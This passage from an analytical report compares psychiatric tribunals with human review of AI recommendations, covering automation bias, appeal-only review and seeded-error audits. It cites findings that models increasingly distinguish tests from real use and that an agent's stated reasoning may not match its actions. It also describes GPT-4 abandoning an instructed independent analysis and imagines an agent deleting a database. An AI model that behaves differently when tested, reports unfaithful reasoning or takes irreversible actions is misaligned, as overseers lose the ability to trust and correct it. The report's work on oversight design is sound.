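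Participants also suggested giving patients the psychiatrist's and social worker's evidence in writing before the hearing, so that patients could correct mistakes with their solicitor. This would require little and would draw on the patient's own knowledge. Several participants had found errors in the reports, including a misdescribed offending history, and two said that panels had left them to correct the errors themselves.

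Scotland's records were too poor to show whether its mental health tribunal rubber-stamped applications. Four patients said that the tribunal accepted 97% to 99% of them. Stavert and colleagues found that it granted 71% between 2006 and 2017, but the other 29% were not all refusals. The tribunal used 15 outcome categories, and two of them, "revoked" and "revocation", covered orders ended by either the tribunal or the applicant, sometimes without a hearing. If panels decided only 73 of every 100 applications and granted 71, they would have accepted 97% of those they decided, which would match the patients' figure. The researchers also could not link applications to individuals, so they could not follow anyone from one hearing to the next.

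### Ireland's plan to publish every decision

Ireland's Mental Health Bill 2024, as the government published it that July, would let the public read review board decisions. The Mental Health Commission, which oversees the system, would have to publish anonymised versions of all review board decisions every quarter (Kelly, 2024, *Ireland’s Mental Health Bill 2024*). It could withhold a decision only if, in exceptional circumstances, publication would still identify someone.

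Irish hospitals admitted 1,951 people involuntarily in 2023 and changed the status of another 565 from voluntary to involuntary. Boards might therefore publish a couple of thousand decisions a year, few enough for a small research team to read them all. The team could see which boards described what each patient had done and which used the same paragraph for everyone.

Publishing decisions might improve how boards write their reasons more than how they decide. Israeli boards often failed to give proper reasons even though the law required them. A board could also copy its reasons from the psychiatrist. Readers could detect this only by seeing the psychiatrist's report, and publishing that would seriously intrude on the patient's privacy. The details that identify a patient are also often the ones that justify the detention, so anonymising a decision can remove its substance and leave the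 stock phrases.

Other parts of the Bill may do more to strengthen scrutiny. An independent psychiatrist would examine the patient before each hearing, so the board would always have one medical opinion from outside the hospital. The assessment of the patient's social circumstances, however, would come from a professional on the hospital's staff who is involved in the patient's care and is not a psychiatrist. The treating psychiatrist could submit a report but would not have to.

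Irish psychiatrists have reportedly revoked detention orders to avoid a hearing. The Bill would also let patients who are discharged before a hearing ask the board to decide whether they met the grounds for detention when the psychiatrist made the order, rather than on the day of the hearing. The board could then distinguish bad recommendations from those that were right at the time but no longer applied because the patient had recovered. But only some patients would ask, and the board would have to reconstruct their earlier condition largely from the hospital's notes.

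### Judging the case before seeing the advice

AI researchers can assign features at random, so their experiments are better evidence of cause than anything from the tribunals, although the participants are rarely doing their real jobs. *Show me the evidence* (2026) divides remedies for over-reliance into two main kinds. Some help people understand how reliable the AI system is, and others make them weigh the evidence themselves. One way to make reviewers weigh the evidence is to hide the AI system's answer until they have given their own.

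The case for hiding the recommendation is strong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% and 20% correctly. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that tutors and lay people who saw AI suggestions about teaching decisions made more errors on the questions the AI system got wrong than people who saw no suggestions.

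In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested whether making a judgement before seeing advice protects people when the advice is bad. They asked 150 people in Spain to read witness testimony in three criminal cases and rate each defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI system also rated guilt, and in one case its rating contradicted the testimony. Half the participants saw the AI's rating before giving their own, and the others gave theirs first.

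In the case with the wrong rating, 66% of the people who judged before seeing it were right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen it. The people who had judged first were then shown the rating and had to confirm or change their judgment. Only 43% of them were right after this step, which was not significantly better than the 34% among people who had seen the rating from the start.

Only 25 of the 150 people adopted the wrong rating. Another 58 gave the right answer, so the other 67 must have chosen "medium". Bad advice seems to have left people unsure more often than it persuaded them. In a tribunal, the effect of that uncertainty would depend on which side the law favours when the panel is in doubt.

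A second experiment, with 260 people and clearer evidence, also found that people judged better before they saw wrong advice. When the testimony pointed to innocence and the AI suggested guilt, people who judged before seeing the advice put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 for those who saw the advice first.

Reviewers therefore form a better opinion when asked for a judgement before seeing the recommendation, but many abandon it after seeing the recommendation. An organisation could keep the benefit by recording the first opinion and sending the case to someone else whenever the reviewer changes that opinion. These experiments didn't test this, and it would take more staff time.

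People's confidence in their first answer also matters. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports 206 trials in which someone's first answer differed from the AI system's. People switched to the system's answer 82% of the time when they had been least confident and 36% when they had been most confident. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for whether each answer was right. Judging first will therefore help most where reviewers are confident for good reasons. The analysis covered only 27 people, and the researchers had not planned it in advance.

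In a randomised trial, doctors who made their own judgement before seeing an AI's analysis did no better overall than doctors who saw the analysis first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 American doctors difficult diagnostic cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to discuss them. The score without AI help was 75%. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who worked alone before seeing it scored 82%, a difference that could easily be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the analysis first did about nine percentage points better.

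This does not contradict the Spanish results. GPT-4 scored close to 90% on these cases by itself, so following it was usually a good idea, and the trial did not plant errors to test whether doctors would catch them. Even so, scores for the diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases after doctors saw the AI analysis, and rose in 52.

The trial also found a problem with using AI systems as second reviewers. The researchers told GPT-4 to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers. Yet when it was shown those answers, its own list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it was not. An organisation that wants two independent opinions should keep each reviewer from seeing the other's, because telling a reviewer to ignore it may not work.

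### The design of reviewers' work

Reviewers also have to keep paying attention for months. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) adopts four conditions for effective oversight. A reviewer must have the power to intervene, know enough to recognise a problem, control their own attention, and want to do the job properly. Rules such as the EU AI Act deal mainly with power and knowledge, while attention and motivation depend more on what the job is like.

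The researchers held workshops with four groups of psychologists or computer scientists. Participants had 20 minutes to check how an AI system had graded 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test but found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for the system's typical mistakes or concentrating on borderline grades. The researchers drew up 12 recommendations for designing such work, but they studied participants' experience rather than how many errors participants caught. Reviewers who concentrate on borderline grades could also miss mistakes the system made with high confidence.

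*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes eight tutors on a university statistics course who reviewed an AI learning assistant. Every week for three months, each tutor had to read at least five of the assistant's conversations with students and comment on how it had behaved. After six weeks, the tutors described the work as tedious and said they had no idea whether their comments made any difference.

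In the ninth week, the researchers introduced six changes. Tutors could now filter the conversations, save them, share them with each other, message students and receive feedback on their comments. The researchers also revised the assistant's instructions once, using what the tutors had written so far. Tutors liked the filter, which let them pick more interesting conversations, and sharing gave them a sense of community. They still doubted that their work mattered, because they could not see their comments leading to continued improvements.

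The tutors also had no agreed standard for how the assistant should behave. One noticed that they had criticised it in one conversation for something they wanted it to do in another. A better interface could have shown them where they disagreed, but someone in charge of the course had to set the standard. Psychiatric tribunals at least start from a legal standard, though members may interpret it differently.

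The study covered eight tutors and about three weeks of the new interface, so it cannot show how most reviewers would respond. It also did not measure whether the tutors found more of the assistant's mistakes. Faas and colleagues point out that making the work more rewarding carries a risk. Some tutors enjoyed learning from the assistant's answers, but reviewers who learn their standards from a system may become worse at judging it independently.

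### Review only on appeal

If people cannot stay alert while checking every decision, they could check fewer. In *How AI can learn from the law*, Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023) propose that an AI system decide first and a human review the decision only if someone asks. They focus on medical decisions, such as who gets a donated kidney, but think the idea would also work in lending and other fields.

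Their main argument is that experts are scarce and would have more time for each case. People who appeal also bring information that the system lacked. An algorithm might sensibly account for the distance between a kidney donor and a patient, for example, but not for how long an organ takes to reach Hawaii. Psychologists call a rare but decisive fact a "broken-leg cue", after a model that predicts a professor will go to the cinema but has no data on the professor's newly broken leg. An appeal therefore has two features from the table: separate evidence and someone who wants the decision rejected.

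Human review of every case can also do harm, because reviewers overturn sound decisions. Most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied did worse by overriding the algorithm than they would have done by following it.

The proposal is based on an analogy with American courts and uses no data, but a worked example can show when it would stop more errors. Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 decisions, 500 of them wrong, and an agency can pay for 1,000 hours of review. Reviewers catch 20% of the errors they review if they check every decision and 80% if they check only appeals. Both appeal rows below also include 250 appeals against correct decisions.

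| Arrangement | Cases reviewed | Time per case | Errors stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every case | 10,000 | 6 minutes | 100 |
| Appeal only, half of those wronged appeal | 500 | 2 hours | 200 |
| Appeal only, a tenth of those wronged appeal | 300 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 40 |

Appeals stop more errors only if

share of wronged people who appeal > catch rate when reviewing everything ÷ catch rate on appeal

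Here, 25% of wronged people would have to appeal. That share would be 17% if reviewers who checked everything caught only 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, and about 75% if they caught 59.6%, as participants did in Yan's experiment.

Reviewing only appealed decisions also means that fewer sound decisions are overturned by mistake. If reviewers wrongly overturn 1% of the sound decisions they see, they would overturn 95 of them by checking every decision, nearly as many as the errors they corrected. They would overturn two or three by reviewing only the appeals.

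### Errors that nobody contests

The value of review then depends largely on how many wronged people appeal, and that number varies widely. Tens of thousands of English patients apply to the tribunal each year, but in Virginia only two appeals reached the circuit courts in a month when judges committed about 750 people. Patients who do not understand their rights are especially unlikely to appeal.

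Cohen, Babic and colleagues recognise that better-off people may be more likely to appeal. They suggest free "appeal assistants", similar to public defenders, and perhaps a payment to people who win. They also consider fees, penalties for frivolous appeals and letting reviewers choose which appeals to hear. These last three measures would save time, but fees would deter poor people with good cases as well as people with bad ones. Paying for assistants would use some of the money the agency saved by reviewing fewer cases.

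Some errors are hard to see in a single case. Cohen, Babic and colleagues cite a hospital algorithm that used the cost of past care to estimate how much care patients needed. Less had been spent on Black patients than on others with the same level of need, so the algorithm recommended fewer resources for them. A patient would have had little reason to suspect this. Reviewers might notice the pattern if they looked at many appeals together, as the researchers propose, but not if the patients affected had never appealed. People also rarely contest errors in their favour, such as a loan that the lender should have refused.

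Automatic review reaches people who would never appeal. Ireland and South Korea both use it for psychiatric detention. Ireland has about 50 new involuntary admissions and changes of status a week, few enough to give each patient a hearing and an independent examination. The Korean committees received nearly 700 cases a week in their first full year and decided most of them on paper. If an organisation requires automatic review without funding it, reviewers may sign off on every case but correct few errors.

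England combines both approaches in one system. Patients can apply for a hearing, and those who do not apply get one automatically. An agency using AI could review most decisions only when someone appeals, but automatically review those that affect people who are unlikely to object. It could also review a random sample of uncontested decisions to estimate how many errors appeals miss.

Appeals also work only if the mistake can still be corrected. A patient who wins can go home, though they can't get back the weeks already lost, and a lender can reconsider a loan. But if an AI agent deletes the only copy of a database, or a hospital gives a kidney to someone else, a successful appeal can't undo the loss. Those decisions need review before anyone acts on them, even if most of the recommendations are sound.

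## Detecting rubber-stamping in AI oversight, and the limits of the comparison

An organisation that has people review an AI system's recommendations needs a way to check whether those reviewers stop its errors. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by whether it reduces harm, as EDPS does. In their framework, reviewers can miss a problem because they lack the right information, overlook what matters in it or misinterpret it. Reviewers who notice the problem may still have no effective way to intervene.

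Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways of checking whether an organisation meets the EU AI Act's requirements. An auditor with a checklist can ask whether the system has a stop button and whether reviewers know about automation bias. This is cheap, but the welfare officer who approved all 1,000 recommendations would pass. An auditor can instead watch reviewers at work and count how many bad outputs they detect. This takes money and expertise, and the results may not hold in another setting or after a software update.

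Langer and colleagues suggest adding a test when the checklist results are unclear. That would miss the welfare officer, whose answers would all be clear. Testing wherever the stakes are high would be better. In a self-assessment checklist for EU institutions, EDPS (2026) similarly calls for more robust oversight where the risk to people is greater.

### Reading time, refusals and sources

Decision time is informative only when compared with the time needed to read the material. If a file has 3,000 words and people read 250 words a minute, one reading takes 12 minutes. An organisation can report the share of approvals made in less than 12 minutes. The average decision time is less useful, because a few long cases can hide hundreds of instant approvals.

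A quick approval can still be sensible, because there is less reason to check when errors are rare. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a reviewer who wants to minimise total working time, including the time that someone later spends dealing with missed errors. If *e* is again the share of recommendations that are wrong, then

best checking time = *k* × ln(*e* ÷ *t*), where *t* = *k* ÷ (*m* − *r*)

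Here *k* is the average time it takes to find an error when there is one, *m* is the time lost to a missed error, and *r* is the time needed to repair an error the reviewer finds, all in minutes. In Lijo's example, *k* is 5, *m* is 600 and *r* is 10. The reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each case if 10% of cases are wrong, 50 seconds if 1% are wrong, and no time if fewer than 0.85% are wrong.

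A reviewer who wrongly believes that errors are rare will be just as quick. When Lijo told an AI reviewer that drafts contained a tenth as many errors as they really did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. An organisation that wants to justify very short reviews therefore needs evidence about the error rate. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%, auditors would have to check 352 outputs and find no errors. The model also measures the harm from mistakes in minutes, which suits a business report better than a wrongful detention. Lijo has not tested the model on people.

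Reviewers can inflate their recorded review time by leaving the file open while they do something else. The record may also overstate or understate the time they spent, for example if they read the file the day before.

To interpret an overturn rate, an organisation can have independent experts decide a random sample of cases without seeing the recommendations. This estimates the error rate, which sets a ceiling on the catch rate. The experts should also check the refusals. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos disagreed with 44% of planted errors and 10% of correct assessments. If 5% of the assessments were wrong, such experts would disagree with 11.7% of all assessments. They would look vigilant, but about four out of five of their disagreements would be mistaken.

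The experts also revised 21% of their own ratings after seeing a planted error, hardly more than the 17% they revised after seeing a correct assessment. Auditors should therefore record what reviewers decide as well as whether they notice a problem.

Overturn rates can also change because different cases reach the reviewer. By June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, according to Anthropic. If people exempt the routine commands, they will refuse a larger share of the rest without reviewing them any more carefully.

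Software can record which documents a reviewer opened besides the recommendation, but someone has to check whether those documents could have contradicted it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a faithful guide to what the agent would do. A log might show that they consulted the plan, but the agent produced it, so it was not an independent source. Reviewers can also open documents without reading them.

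*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers give reasons when they agree as well as when they disagree, and that organisations audit a sample of agreements. This would work better if each reason had to cite a fact from a source that the AI system did not write. Auditors would also have to make sure reviewers weren't getting their reasons from another AI system.

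### An audit with 200 seeded errors

A seeded error shows what a reviewer does with a bad recommendation, which the tribunal researchers could not observe. Airports already use this method with X-ray machines that project images of guns and bombs onto pictures of real luggage, and many airports retrain security officers who miss too many. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that officers at one European airport caught 88% of these images.

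Suppose a welfare agency's reviewers decide 10,000 cases in a month, and auditors have planted 200 wrong recommendations among them. The auditors intercept any planted recommendation that a reviewer approves, so nobody loses benefits because of the test. Reviewers stop 27 of the 200, a catch rate of 13.5%, close to the 13.6% in Anthropic's test of dangerous commands.

With only 200 seeds, the 95% confidence interval for this figure, calculated by Wilson's method, runs from 9.4% to 18.9%. This is enough to reject a claim that reviewers catch even a fifth of such errors, but too imprecise to detect a modest improvement. If reviewers stopped 36 of 200 seeds the next month (18%), the difference could easily be chance. Halving the width of the interval would take about 800 seeds, and reviewers would spend a lot of time on fictional cases.

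The figures for individual reviewers would be much less reliable. If 20 equally careful reviewers each saw ten seeds, about five would catch none by chance, and a manager who disciplined them would be punishing people at random.

The catch rate also has to be compared with the refusal rate for real recommendations, because reviewers who refused at random would stop some seeds too. Suppose the reviewers refused 147 of the 9,800 real recommendations, or 1.5%. They were nine times as likely to refuse a seed as a real recommendation, so they must have been responding to something in the cases.

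An agency can also use the seeded errors to estimate how many real errors there were. Suppose investigators confirm that 13 of the 147 refusals were correct. If reviewers catch real errors as often as seeded ones, there were about 13 ÷ 0.135, or 96, real errors, and about 83 of them went through. The two ends of the confidence interval for the catch rate give totals of 69 and 138, and the true uncertainty is wider because the 13 is also subject to chance.

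### When seeds are unrealistic

That estimate fails if seeds are easier to spot than real errors. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 airport officers to rate 600 projected images, and the ratings suggested that 34% of such images had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. If 34% of the agency's seeds also looked fake, its result might break down like this:

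| Seeds | Number | Stopped | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked fake | 68 | 20 | 29% |
| Looked real | 132 | 7 | 5% |
| All | 200 | 27 | 13.5% |

If reviewers catch real errors only as often as they catch the realistic seeds, the 13 they caught imply about 245 real errors instead of 96. The agency would have missed 232 of them while believing it had missed 83. Seeds that are harder to catch than real errors would make the agency overestimate how many it had missed.

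It takes work to create planted errors that test reviewers well. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes planting 100 errors in scientific papers. The first versions were so basic that AI reviewers caught them all. Better ones required deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure. An agency testing its reviewers could similarly remove the document that justifies a recommendation.

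*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) proposes changing one thing in a verified case, so that the auditor knows exactly what is wrong. Independent experts can then check the altered case. In *Tampered ML* (2026), independent experts compared an original experiment with an altered version, chose the sounder one, and then judged whether the planted flaw was fair and consequential.

Seeding also changes the behaviour it measures, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. In the agency's audit, adding 200 seeded errors to the 96 real ones would triple the number of errors that reviewers met. They might be more alert than in a normal month, so the audit could overstate the share of errors they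 usually catch.

This could be a benefit if the seeding continued. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found that planted targets helped people find rare real ones in a letter-search task, but mainly when the planted and real targets looked alike. Reviewers who get used to seeds with wrong income figures may therefore be no better at noticing a wrong identity.

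An organisation could game the exercise by training its reviewers on the seeds. An outsider can help prevent this by keeping a secret set. After Anthropic strengthened its classifier against simulated attacks from Apollo Research, a safety company, Apollo retested it on attacks Anthropic had never had access to.

A single catch rate can also hide the most serious failures. The agency's reviewers would still have a 13.5% catch rate if they had stopped 27 of 180 minor errors and none of 20 severe ones. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* discusses this general problem with averages.

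### Where AI review differs from a tribunal

South Korea's committees struggled with 3,000 cases a month, and AI systems can produce far more. The higher volume makes the tribunal lesson about caseload more important, but it weakens the argument for copying tribunals by giving every decision a hearing.

An AI system can also repeat one error across all its cases, whereas different psychiatrists make at least some different mistakes. Suppose a faulty rule wrongs 100 people, and reviewers have an independent 5% chance of noticing it in each case. Reviewing the cases separately would help about five people. But there is a 99.4% chance that someone notices the fault at least once, and if the agency then searches for other cases with the same fault, it can help all 100.

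Tracing errors back to their source therefore matters more in AI oversight than in tribunals, and missing many errors in individual cases may matter less. Gaube and colleagues include this tracing in their framework as "systemic oversight", in which people look for patterns across many outputs and change the system. It fails if every reviewer has the same blind spot, because then nobody will notice the fault in any case.

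The lessons about written explanations and questioning the recommender are weaker for AI systems, whose reasons can be persuasive without being accurate. Psychiatrists can be persuasive too, but Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took an AI system's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. They also cite evidence that an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions. This makes evidence that the system did not supply more valuable.

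AI reviewers may react differently. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analysed 4,551 judgements and found that elaborate records of how a task was done made some AI reviewers reject correct work, but did not make them miss more errors. An organisation that adds a second AI system as a check should therefore also measure how often that system rejects correct work.

English tribunals include a psychiatrist with much the same training as the one who recommends detention. People who review a very capable AI system may know less than it does, so if they ask about its grounds, they may be unable to assess the answer. Seeded errors still help up to a point, because an auditor who couldn't have produced a sound recommendation can still falsify one fact in it. But auditors can't plant the kinds of error that nobody can recognise, so the catch rate gives no information about them.

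Reviewers may also become less able over time. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of AI wears away the skills people need to oversee it. They add that careless approvals could become training data for later models, which would learn from the mistakes reviewers missed. This is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from older kinds of automation. If they are right, a catch rate measured in a reviewer's first month will soon be too high.

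Often nobody affected by an AI system's recommendation is there to object. A patient can tell a tribunal that the alleged attack never happened, but a customer doesn't know that an AI agent is about to delete their records. This limits how far the benefits of hearing patients apply to AI oversight, and gives organisations more reason to appoint someone to argue for refusal.

People may also treat an AI system's advice differently from an expert's. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes a randomised experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, who were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade if they believed an AI system had given it. The Dutch experiments on teachers' contracts showed no such difference. If the Monash result is more typical, the evidence from tribunals understates how much people will defer to AI.

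### Replays, altered facts and later outcomes

AI recommendations are easier to test than psychiatrists' opinions. A psychiatrist who examines a patient twice will remember the first visit, but an auditor can give an AI system the same file many times and see whether its advice is consistent.

The auditor can also change one fact in a set of files and check whether the AI system's recommendations change. In North Carolina in 1975, psychiatrists recommended commitment at almost the same rate whether or not there was evidence of danger. To look for the same fault in an AI system, the auditor could remove every reference to danger from the files. The auditor can then find out which grounds affect the recommendations before a reviewer sees any cases.

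These tests rely on the system behaving the same way when nobody is testing it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Auditors should therefore make altered files look like ordinary work and compare the results with recommendations from live cases.

Later outcomes can settle some questions, such as whether a deleted file was needed or a borrower repaid a loan. But even with AI, a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, just as a tribunal never learns how a detained patient would have fared if released.

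An organisation with outcome data can compare its reviewers' final decisions with what would have happened if it had followed every recommendation. CNIL (2024), France's data protection authority, notes that human intervention can make results worse. English tribunals have no such comparison, so nobody knows how often they improve on the psychiatrist's advice when they reject it.

### Does human approval mainly shift blame?

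Some critics doubt that human approval prevents many errors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, describe a trap in which policymakers respond to an algorithm's weaknesses by adding a human to the process. Others argue that this human becomes a scapegoat for failures by the system's designers or the organisation that uses it, and that shifting blame is the main use of the human's approval.

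Experiments support part of this argument. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four studies in which 1,801 people considered a mistake by a two-member team handling bank loans. Participants assigned a human team member 7 to 14 points more responsibility on a 100-point scale when the other member was an AI system instead of a person. They did this even when they imagined themselves as the human, and nothing in the story suggested that the human was at fault. The cases were fictional, and the human was a teammate, not a reviewer. The studies show that the human is likely to get the blame, but not why organisations require human approval.

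The usual reply is that reviewers who can change the outcome are more than scapegoats. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone while an AI system left them one, two, four or six possible actions. People with only one action felt less responsible for a crash, but those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. The paper concludes that designers can narrow a reviewer's options if a meaningful choice remains, and warns against "pseudo-choices" that only look meaningful.

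However, the AI system always left the correct action available, so participants performed best when they had no choice. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a reviewer with a real choice would correct a system that makes mistakes. People who feel responsible may take more care, but they still need time and information to find an error.

A seeded audit offers a fairer basis for blame because it shows how often reviewers catch each kind of seeded error. If nearly all of them miss one kind, it makes little sense to blame the person who happened to approve a real error like it. If most of them catch it, it is reasonable to ask why one reviewer missed the real error. An organisation that knows its reviewers catch 13.5% of errors, and still relies on their approval, is responsible for most of the errors they miss. Organisations that benefit from having someone to blame have little reason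 to commission such an audit, so a regulator may have to require it.
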